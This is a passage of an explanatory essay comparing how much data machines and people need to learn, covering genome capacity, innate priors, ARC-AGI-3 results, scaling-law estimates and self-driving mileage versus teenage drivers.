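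On this task, the networks did not need more visual experience than the chicks. But after training the networks, the researchers added a final layer and taught it to tell the two objects apart, using labelled images from eleven of the twelve ranges of angles, and then tested it on the twelfth. The chicks received no labels and had seen their object from only one range. The comparison shows that the networks had extracted the information needed for recognition, but not that they could have used it without the extra training.

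The chicks needed suitable experience as well. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with normal surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. None of these studies tested learning about gravity, causes or tool use, so networks might still need far more data than animals to learn about those.

### What the genome can hold

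Evolution is an obvious source of whatever infants and chicks know without having learned it. Some people therefore call it humanity's pretraining, and say that a language model's long training only makes up for the head start that evolution gives a child. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such pretraining, since it could not store the trained weights of a frontier model, which take up terabytes.

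Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, but that allows a whole byte for each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs. There are only four possible letters, so each carries at most two bits:

3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes

The correction strengthens his point. Zador, who arrives at a similar figure for the genome, also estimates what it would take to list every connection in the brain. With 10¹¹ neurons, naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. At 1,000 connections per neuron:

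10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter in it described the brain. The much lower estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the brain that *Lost in translation* discusses is still about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome therefore can't contain a finished adult brain, or anything like a full set of trained weights.

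The genome can contain rules for growing a brain. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size in one line. Zador argues that the genome stores more elaborate rules of this kind, and that most animal behaviour comes from the circuits they produce. A spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches, and a colt can walk within hours of birth.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short description could produce a network that works without training. They used a small network with about 2,000 adjustable numbers to generate the roughly 600,000 weights of a larger one that recognises handwritten digits. They trained the two in alternation, so that the larger network became good at the task while remaining easy to describe. The small network could then generate a fresh copy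 of the larger one that identified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own. A network with random weights identifies 10% correctly, and a fully trained one about 98%.

This 322-fold compression is far less than a human genome would need to achieve, and recognising digits is much simpler than anything a newborn faces. In tests with colour photographs, the generated networks started at a higher level of performance but then improved no faster than other networks did from the same level. When retrained on pictures of clothing, a digit network learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights. So innate skill at one task doesn't necessarily help an animal or a machine learn the next one faster.

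The genome argument also doesn't show how much a small prior can speed up learning. EMPA's fourteen effects and few assumptions about objects would fit on a page, yet they helped it learn hundreds or thousands of times faster than DDQN on most games. If evolution gave people a few assumptions this useful, they would take up very little of the genome.

### What evolution may have supplied instead

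Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggests that most of the knowledge evolution gave the brain is in its reward and loss functions. A loss function measures a learner's error, which training reduces. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with Patel, he says that machine learning mostly uses simple loss functions, such as the accuracy of predicting the next token. Evolution may have produced many complicated ones for different parts of the brain that switch on at different ages, so that a child learns things in a useful order.

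Marblestone builds on a theory by Byrnes, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem, including the cortex, and an older steering subsystem with innate responses. The fear of spiders shows how the two might work together. An innate circuit detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body and triggers a flinch. Part of the amygdala then learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just before. Since the cortex has meanwhile learned what spiders are, the word "spider" comes to trigger the prediction too, as does a friend's warning that there is one on your back. Evolution has to supply only the crude detector and the flinch, and learning extends the fear to situations that no ancestor met. Marblestone thinks that social instincts work in the same way.

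Innate rewards would easily fit in the genome. Patel imagines a thousand of them, each like a line of computer code. At 50 characters a line, they would fill 50 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the genome's capacity.

The chicks, for example, stayed near the first object they saw without being rewarded for it, because of an innate tendency called imprinting. The networks had no such tendency, which is partly why the researchers had to train a final layer before testing them.

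As evidence, Marblestone cites surveys of the mouse brain that found far more varied and unusual cells in the steering regions than in the cortex. Innate circuits would need this variety because their cells have to recognise their intended partners by the molecules on their surfaces, whereas a circuit that learns its connections can repeat a few standard types. But the surveys don't show what most of these cells do or how they connect, and regions that regulate the body might need many cell types for other reasons. Marblestone calls his view a hunch and says he doesn't know how the brain learns so much from so little.

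Marblestone and Zador disagree about where most evolved knowledge is located, since Marblestone doubts that the parts of the brain that learn contain much of it at birth. On either view, a network that starts with random weights and a simple loss function has to learn things that an animal gets from its genes. Zador concludes that training such a network corresponds to both evolution and individual learning, so comparing it with one animal's lifetime leaves out most of the process that produced the animal's abilities. Evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of individuals, although very little of what happened to them could pass into the genome.

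Patel also has a reply that does not depend on the size of the genome. He writes that even if pretraining is a way of catching up with evolution, it doesn't explain why models need so much data for each skill they learn afterwards. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but a pretrained model needs examples from hundreds of experts to learn a single skill. Anyone who wants to explain this by priors too would have to show that what a model learns from text prepares it less well for new skills than evolution and upbringing prepare a person.

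## How fast do machines learn once they too have prior knowledge?

One way to test Patel's claim that pretrained models still learn slowly is to give such a model something new and count how much experience it needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 to do this and released it in March 2026. The test has 135 small video games, of which 25 are public and 110 are private and harder.

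### Games without instructions

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and nothing on the screen changes until the player acts. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, but nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal.

The designers tried to give people and machines similar starting points, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. The games rely only on core knowledge: objects persist and can collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, so players get none of the hints that Dubey and colleagues had to hide. The designers also treated two games as too similar if a single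 program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on the games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a game stayed in the set only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. A typical person can't solve all of them. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports figures for the public games that add up to 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42%, solved the whole game. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

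The score for each level compares the number of actions a model takes, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (h/a)²

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. The score is the square of the ratio of the baseline to the model's actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the testers stop the run. Later levels count for more, and a small bonus for beating the baseline can't make up for levels the model never finished. Because of the squaring and the cut-off, a model that scores 1% may have learned slowly or not at all, so the score doesn't mean that it learns a hundredth as fast as people.

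Only moves count as actions. A model can reason at length between them, so the score measures sample efficiency and ignores computation.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. After noticing a partial resemblance, a model would assume the new game worked just like the familiar one and use its moves to test things that didn't apply. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. Pretraining had given these models a prior that was wrong for the game, like the assumption that sent Dubey's players straight to the princess.

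Often a model correctly identified what a key did but failed to work out how to use it. Sometimes it won a level by luck and inferred the wrong rule. For example, Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, having wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing things and matching shapes, but it kept clicking on the targets.

Part of the trouble came from the harness, the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's moves back to the game. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from a list of recent moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI let it keep its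 reasoning and summarise older material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

ARC Prize now reports scores under two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long sessions. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's technical report, *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

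| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The direct comparison with people comes from the adapted setup, where GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so the model needed fewer actions than the typical successful player. On hard levels, though, the baseline may come from only two or three people. Once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected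 models that could solve the games to still need many more actions than people.

The standard setup's advantage is that it treats every company's model alike. The adapted setup is fairer for comparing models with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only notes to rely on would surely need more moves too.

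GPT-6 Astra's advantage in actions was expensive. Its run at the highest setting cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

A more serious doubt is whether the models had practised on similar tasks. The foundation believes that companies had trained models, deliberately or not, on many tasks resembling its two earlier tests. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code without being told it. Keeping the games private stops a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train it on thousands of imitations. If GPT-6 had such practice, its few dozen actions per level came after long preparation. People also have years of experience with puzzles and games, so this would make the starting points harder to compare. It wouldn't show that the model learned nothing during play.

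Written records can help a model learn in context. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model, small enough after compression to run on one graphics card. The agent tests a guess about a game's rules with a short series of moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

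Such additions can also contain hidden human help. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. In earlier trials by the foundation, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The harness's designers had worked with a few public games, and their strategies suited some games better than others. The official scores therefore exclude systems made specially for the test.

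ARC-AGI-3 gives strong evidence that a pretrained network can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from as few actions as people need. It covers only games with fixed rules and definite endings, most of which people can finish in minutes. Learning a profession takes years, and nobody has run an equally controlled comparison over that length of time.

### Learning from scratch with a world model

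Some programs have become much more sample-efficient without pretraining, by learning a world model and practising inside it. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, learns to predict how a game will respond, then searches through possible actions and their predicted results. It also revisits old experience with its improved model, so it learns more from each real move.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each. It beat the human baseline on 15 of them, and its median score was 1.29 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1.

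The average hides enormous differences between games.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

EfficientZero V2 does best on games that give points often and reward quick reactions, and worst on games where a player must explore a maze or complete a long series of steps before scoring. On nine games, including Frostbite, the human baseline is higher than the score of every deep-learning program in the comparison. Prior knowledge is a likely explanation, since a person can guess what is worth trying in a maze before earning any points.

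Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. The task is hard because the player has to gather materials and make a series of tools in the right order. The agent first learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised by reinforcement learning inside that model, which generated the results of its actions. It did better than earlier agents that had used 100 times as much data, though it obtained a diamond in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

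In another experiment, the researchers trained the world model on all 2,500 hours of video but gave it the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of those hours. It still learned most of what it would have learned about how actions change the game if it had been given all the actions. A system might therefore learn how the world behaves from plentiful video and need only a little data on the effects of its own actions. But 2,500 hours is still far more play than a person needs to find a diamond.

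Byrnes doesn't think imagined practice removes the gap. If a program needed 100 real games to learn the rules of a board game and played 40 million more in its own model, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about the program. Imagined games don't count toward sample efficiency because they provide no new information about the world. But they take computation, which is mostly what replaces the missing data in these programs.

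### Training on less text

Language models can also learn more from a limited amount of text, most simply by training on it repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text each time.

The BabyLM competition tests how well language models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. On the organisers' tests, which concentrate on grammar and the understanding of short passages, the winning models in the first round, in 2023, outscored models trained on trillions of words. The winners used a design called LTG-BERT and learned by filling in missing words. The best design in the second round combined this with predicting the next word. Many teams had tried giving their models simple text before harder text, as one might teach a child, but this mostly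 brought little or no improvement. In the second round, no model that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own models, and models trained with more computation tended to do better.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a network needs trillions of words to learn grammar. They are much less informative about common sense or factual knowledge, where a model trained on 100 million words cannot match a frontier model.

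Synthetic data can help models learn more from the same amount of real text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to write one from the other. They then added new documents generated by this model to the training text. The resulting language models gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Separate documents often express the same idea, and the method uses this connection, which a model trained on each document by itself can easily fail to learn.

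Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, gave a network a prior that contained no human knowledge. Before training it on ordinary text, mathematics or code, they trained it on grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. Each sequence had a different rule, which the network had to infer from the earlier part of the sequence. After 160 million tokens of this training, the network learned about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without it. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead helped less. The gain is small beside a gap of 100,000 times or more, but it shows that some useful prior knowledge is abstract and takes little training to supply.

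### What a new skill still costs

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel claims that each new skill takes hundreds of experts. As evidence, he cites job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. They recruit specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. The experts write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. If people learned like this, Patel writes, learning to polish a Word file would take decades of courses with hundreds of professors teaching at once. A student might also do a textbook problem only once or twice, far less often than a model attempts each task in reinforcement learning.

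Reinforcement learning needs so many attempts partly because each one provides little information. An attempt that a checker marks only as right or wrong yields at most one bit. If the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, each try yields about 0.08 bits on average. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that, for the longest chains of reasoning, a model gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens it generates. In pretraining, by contrast, it can learn something from every token.

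People usually learn more from each attempt than machines do. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, attributes some of this to a value function, a learner's running estimate of how well it is doing. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it before the game ends. Patel adds that young researchers learn from a mentor's conversation and code, without anyone designing a series of scored exercises.

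Sutskever thinks a value function would mainly save time and that the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does very well after 100 hours of practice. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever says models are like the first, only more so.

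He grants that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better way of learning, not just a complicated innate prior. He says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them freely. He also allows that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make their way of learning harder to reproduce.

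The argument is good evidence against an innate module for algebra but weaker evidence against a broad prior. EMPA's assumptions about objects and contact were not specific to any game, yet they sped up its learning in nearly every one. An understanding of objects, quantities, causes and other people's intentions could likewise help with subjects that didn't exist when it evolved. Students also have language and years of schooling before they start calculus.

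A model's level of skill doesn't settle the matter either, because Sutskever's claim was about how much practice it takes to become good. He already accepted in the interview that models were better than the average person at mathematics and programming. Since then, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Neither proof shows how much practice the model needed.

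In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, O'Neill replies to Patel that the gap measures the wrong learning process. He agrees that training is grotesquely wasteful, but it happens only once and produces a model that goes on to meet new tasks. On the most natural reading, a person's learning should be compared with how the finished model picks up a task in context. Zador's view of training as a combination of evolution and individual learning also supports this comparison.

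ARC-AGI-3 supports this reply for short tasks, since GPT-6 Astra learned the private games in fewer actions than people did, without any expert-written examples of them. It gives less support for long tasks, because people's experience keeps changing how they work for decades, while what a model learns in context must fit into its session or into notes it can find again. Patel already accepts that models learn efficiently in context. The remaining disagreement is whether such learning can become deep enough to replace training, or whether each deep skill will still require large amounts of expert data.

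Patel's evidence on that point comes from what companies buy, which isn't the same as what a model needs. A company that sells one model to millions of users can afford to hire hundreds of experts to make it slightly more reliable. A fairer test would count how many examples a pretrained model and an educated beginner each need to reach the same standard at the same skill. Patel doesn't cite one. Still, if a handful of examples were enough, companies would have little reason to spend billions of dollars a year on expert data.

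### Would a bigger model need less data?

Larger models need less data to reach a given error, and the brain is very large. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, against about 5 trillion weights for a frontier model. If one synapse does roughly the work of one weight, perhaps a network 20 times larger would learn as efficiently as a person. A scaling law allows us to calculate how much data size alone could save:

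L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and training data. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if it reaches the lowest error possible for that amount of computation. At this point, making the model 1% bigger reduces the error by as much as giving it 1% more data:

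α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term, A/N^α, is therefore β/α times the data term, B/D^β. In an infinitely large model the size term disappears, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total error. The amount of data then falls by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) corrected the fit and got about 0.35 and 0.37. The first pair gives an 8.5-fold reduction and the second a 7.1-fold reduction, both a little less than Patel's factor of about 10. A gap of 100,000 would shrink to about 12,000 to 14,000.

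This calculation applies to compute-optimal models. Companies often train a model on much more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Extra text reduces the data term but leaves the size term as it was, so a larger model has more to gain. For a model trained on *k* times the compute-optimal amount for its size, the saving becomes:

(1 + (β/α) × k^β)^(1/β)

| Training text, relative to the compute-optimal amount | Saving with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants | Saving with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants |
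|---|---|---|
| The same | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 10 times | 29-fold | 29-fold |
| 100 times | 140-fold | 180-fold |

Meta trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. By Besiroglu's constants, this is about 90 times the compute-optimal amount. By the same constants, an infinitely large model could match its error with about 90 billion tokens, which is still about 450 times Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for a person.

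Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula can't establish this, because the brain is far outside the range of the data used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. By Patel's figures, the brain has more than 6,000 times as many connections as their largest model had weights, and a person receives a twenty-fifth as much text as their smallest training set. If we apply the formula anyway, with Besiroglu's constants, a brain-sized network trained on 200 million tokens would predict text about as well as a model trained on 1.4 billion tokens with 55 million weights, less than half as many as OpenAI's first GPT model had in 2018.

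An adult is plainly more competent than such a model, but the formula measures prediction error, not competence. Even language models from 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token, so matching a model's prediction error is a poor test of whether a learner has reached human ability. A bigger network might also learn new skills from fewer examples, in context or in later training, without predicting text much better. If the formula holds, enlarging today's models won't by itself reduce the pretraining data they need to anything like the amount a person learns from. Researchers would have to test separately how many examples a much larger model needs to learn a new skill.

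## Does learning to drive show that machines are poor learners?

People who argue that machines learn slowly most often cite driving. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Architects of Intelligence*, LeCun said that a person can learn to drive in 15 hours without crashing into anything, while a car using the reinforcement learning of the time would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learned not to. In *Learning From Observation*, he says that people need 20 hours, programs that imitate human drivers need hundreds of thousands, and reinforcement-learning programs need millions. He concludes that "we're missing something big", which he thinks is a world model. He repeated the comparison at a summit in India in February 2026, as Gairola (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*.

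In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel tries to make the comparison fairer by counting the roughly 16 years a teenager has spent getting a feel for how things move. He says the teenager has still used at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla needed.

### Counting hours instead of miles

Knoche puts the driverless mileage of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at about 200 million miles. He puts Tesla's mileage at 10 billion, nearly all of it in cars that customers supervise while driver-assistance software steers. Waymo has since reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that it adds about 50 million a quarter, so the total had probably reached 320 million by the end of September. Tesla's total had passed 17 billion miles (27.5 billion kilometres)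 by November, according to a notice on the Chinese car site 新浪汽车, *特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). That count may include more kinds of driver assistance than Knoche's.

The table converts miles to hours, which are easier to compare with a human life, by assuming that Waymo's cars average 25 miles an hour and Tesla's 30. At 16 waking hours a day, a sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At 14 hours a day, which is more realistic for a child, the total is about 82,000.

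| Distance | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 93,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 200 million miles | 8 million | 400,000 times | 86 times |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | 11 million | 540,000 times | 117 times |
| Tesla, 10 billion miles | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |
| Tesla, 17 billion miles | 570 million | 28 million times | 6,100 times |

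Tesla's mileage fits Patel's three to four orders of magnitude, but Waymo's gives only about two. Both conversions are crude because they compare hours of driving with all of a child's waking hours, most of which have nothing to do with roads.

Miles driven are also a poor measure of how much data a system learned from, because Waymo's driverless miles mostly came after its system could already drive. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and about a year to drive the next 10 million (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). So it had driven roughly 20 million miles when the Phoenix service opened. At 25 miles an hour, that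 is 800,000 hours, or about nine times as long as a sixteen-year-old has been awake.

A mileage total doesn't show how much of the recorded driving the engineers used for training. A network also learns little more from a thousand trips along the same quiet road than from the first few. Similarly, *Teenagers*, Weast's research summary for IIHS, cites evidence that people learning to drive benefit from varied situations, and that the quality of their practice matters more than the quantity.

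The comparison also omits simulated driving, which makes the machine's data look too small. Waymo trains its software on billions of simulated miles, for which a world model generates camera and laser-scanner readings. Tesla also trains inside a world model, built from its customers' video. At 25 miles an hour, each billion simulated miles adds 40 million hours, or 430 times the teenager's waking life. The dispute over whether to count those hours is the same as the one over games that a program simulates internally.

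### What a learner brings to the first lesson

By the first lesson, a teenager can judge distances, follow moving objects, steer a bicycle and guess that a child may run after a ball. Most teenagers have also spent years watching traffic from the passenger seat. Knoche describes people as "fine-tuned on driving" after about two decades of pretraining. An instructor can also say "check your blind spot" once, and the learner will understand what to do and why, even if the habit takes longer to form. A network that learns only from recordings has to extract the rule from many examples.

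Engineers designed roads for people with these abilities. Signs use words, colours and pictures that adults recognise, and speed limits allow for human reaction times. Getting a licence also depends on earlier learning, since someone who knows neither English nor Welsh can't pass Britain's theory test, however well they handle a car.

Waymo's cars also get help from laser scanners, which measure distance directly, and from maps. They drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), whereas a teenager can drive home from an unfamiliar town.

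Then there is the computer in the car. By Knoche's account, Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory. If each weight takes up half a byte, it can hold at most:

16 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 0.5 bytes per weight = 32 billion weights

This leaves no room for anything else the computer has to do. Companies typically run a frontier language model on machines with about 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Knoche puts the brain at 150 trillion synapses, almost 4,700 times the number of weights in the car. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same error, so he thinks the network's size is probably a dominant reason self-driving systems need so much driving. He also expects every onboard computer to limit reliability, so fully solving the problem might take new hardware.

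Size probably explains some of the gap, but a synapse may not be equivalent to a weight, and the memory limit applies only to the network that steers the real car. Engineers can train a far larger network in a data centre to drive a simulated car. If size explained the whole gap, such a network should learn to drive from about as much practice as a teenager gets, and Knoche cites none that has. Under the scaling formula for language models, which may not apply to driving, even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 7 to 180 in the cases worked out earlier.

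### How well do they drive?

The popular comparison uses two different levels of skill. After 20 hours, a teenager is still a beginner. Weast describes current best practice in the United States as at least 70 hours of supervised driving, followed by a period in which the new driver may not carry other teenagers or drive after 8 p.m. Even with such rules in many states, drivers aged 16 to 19 have over four times as many crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and older, and about three times as many fatal crashes. Their risk is highest in the first months after they get a licence.

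The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) gives rates for narrower age groups, using data from 2014 and 2015. The table shows these rates converted to crashes per million miles, along with two comparisons for Waymo. One is from IIHS, with absolute rates from Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, and the other is from Waymo itself.

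| Drivers | Place and period | Police-reportable crashes | Crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–17 | United States, 2014–15 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Aged 18–19 | United States, 2014–15 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Aged 30–59 | United States, 2014–15 | 3.1–3.3 | 0.9 |
| Aged 60–69 | United States, 2014–15 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| All human drivers | Four cities, 2021–24 (IIHS) | 4.06 | – |
| Waymo without a driver | Four cities, 2021–24 (IIHS) | 1.28 | – |
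| Human benchmark | Five areas, to June 2026 (Waymo) | – | 3.77 |
| Waymo without a driver | Five areas, to June 2026 (Waymo) | – | 0.67 |

Drivers aged 16 or 17 have a police-reportable crash about every 70,000 miles, middle-aged drivers about every 310,000, and Waymo cars about every 780,000.

The rates cover different roads and count crashes differently, so only rows from the same source are closely comparable. For example, Waymo's injury rate is not closely comparable with the national rate for drivers in their sixties, although the two are equal, because Waymo drives in cities, where crashes are more frequent, and counts any crash in which someone alleges an injury. Waymo's human benchmark is about four times the national rate for middle-aged drivers because it leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, and allows for the roughly one-third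 of injury crashes that people never report.

The IIHS comparison is more independent, although it uses mileage that Waymo supplied. *Rise of the machines* counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, judging from the companies' crash reports. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, across several companies, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, in about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Over all four cities, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

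The system that has driven hundreds of millions of miles crashes much less often than experienced drivers, let alone beginners. The average person never reaches Waymo's crash rate on the same streets, however much they practise, so we can't calculate how many times more practice Waymo needed than a human would. Crash rates don't measure skill alone, though. Some teenagers crash because they were speeding or drinking, not because they lack the ability to drive safely, and a computer never gets drowsy. A fairer comparison would be based on how much data a machine needed to drive as well as a new licence-holder, which the mileage totals don't show.

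A company also needs many of its miles as evidence. The AAA Foundation's figures give drivers aged 30 to 59 about 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same underlying rate, *r*, its chance of driving *m* miles without a fatal crash would be:

P = e^(−r × m)

If a fleet averages r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives m miles without a death falls below 5% when r × m reaches about 3. At the rate for human drivers, that takes 250 million miles. Even a fleet with a perfect record would have to drive that far before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was less deadly than human drivers, whereas a teenager only has to take a road test.

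### With the data held equal

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with Waymo's data, because the teenager also has life experience. He imagines giving a machine similar experience. A general-purpose learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds such as Minecraft, watching YouTube videos and reading books, then get 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no algorithm known today would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it already, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

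This is the best argument that the driving comparison reveals a real difference, because it survives the objection about prior experience. It is less safe to infer a difference from the fact that nobody has done it. Eighteen years of virtual life would be an expensive experiment with an uncertain result, and a company that succeeded would still need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove the car safe. Still, investors have put billions of dollars into self-driving cars, and a cheap general method would be worth a great deal to them, so its absence is some evidence of a real difference.

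Even with the same data, the child and the algorithm in the experiment have different starting points, because the algorithm begins without whatever evolution gave the child. If the algorithm failed, the cause could be a worse way of learning, a worse start, or both. Byrnes's conclusion that the brain can do something no existing algorithm can do would hold in any of these cases, but it wouldn't follow that what existing algorithms lack is a better general learning rule.

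Knoche replied that he had been arguing against a cruder version of the claim, and that he agrees AGI doesn't exist yet. He thinks it about 60% likely that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the program that learned Atari games in two hours of play, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 16 terabytes of memory, over a thousand times as much as Tesla's car computer has. He grants that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for navigation and for world models that help a learner in new situations, but he doubts they would make the job far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The resulting network would be too big for a car, and he expects human-like learning to take more computation in any case. Byrnes had already rejected both the size and the cost explanations, without explaining why.

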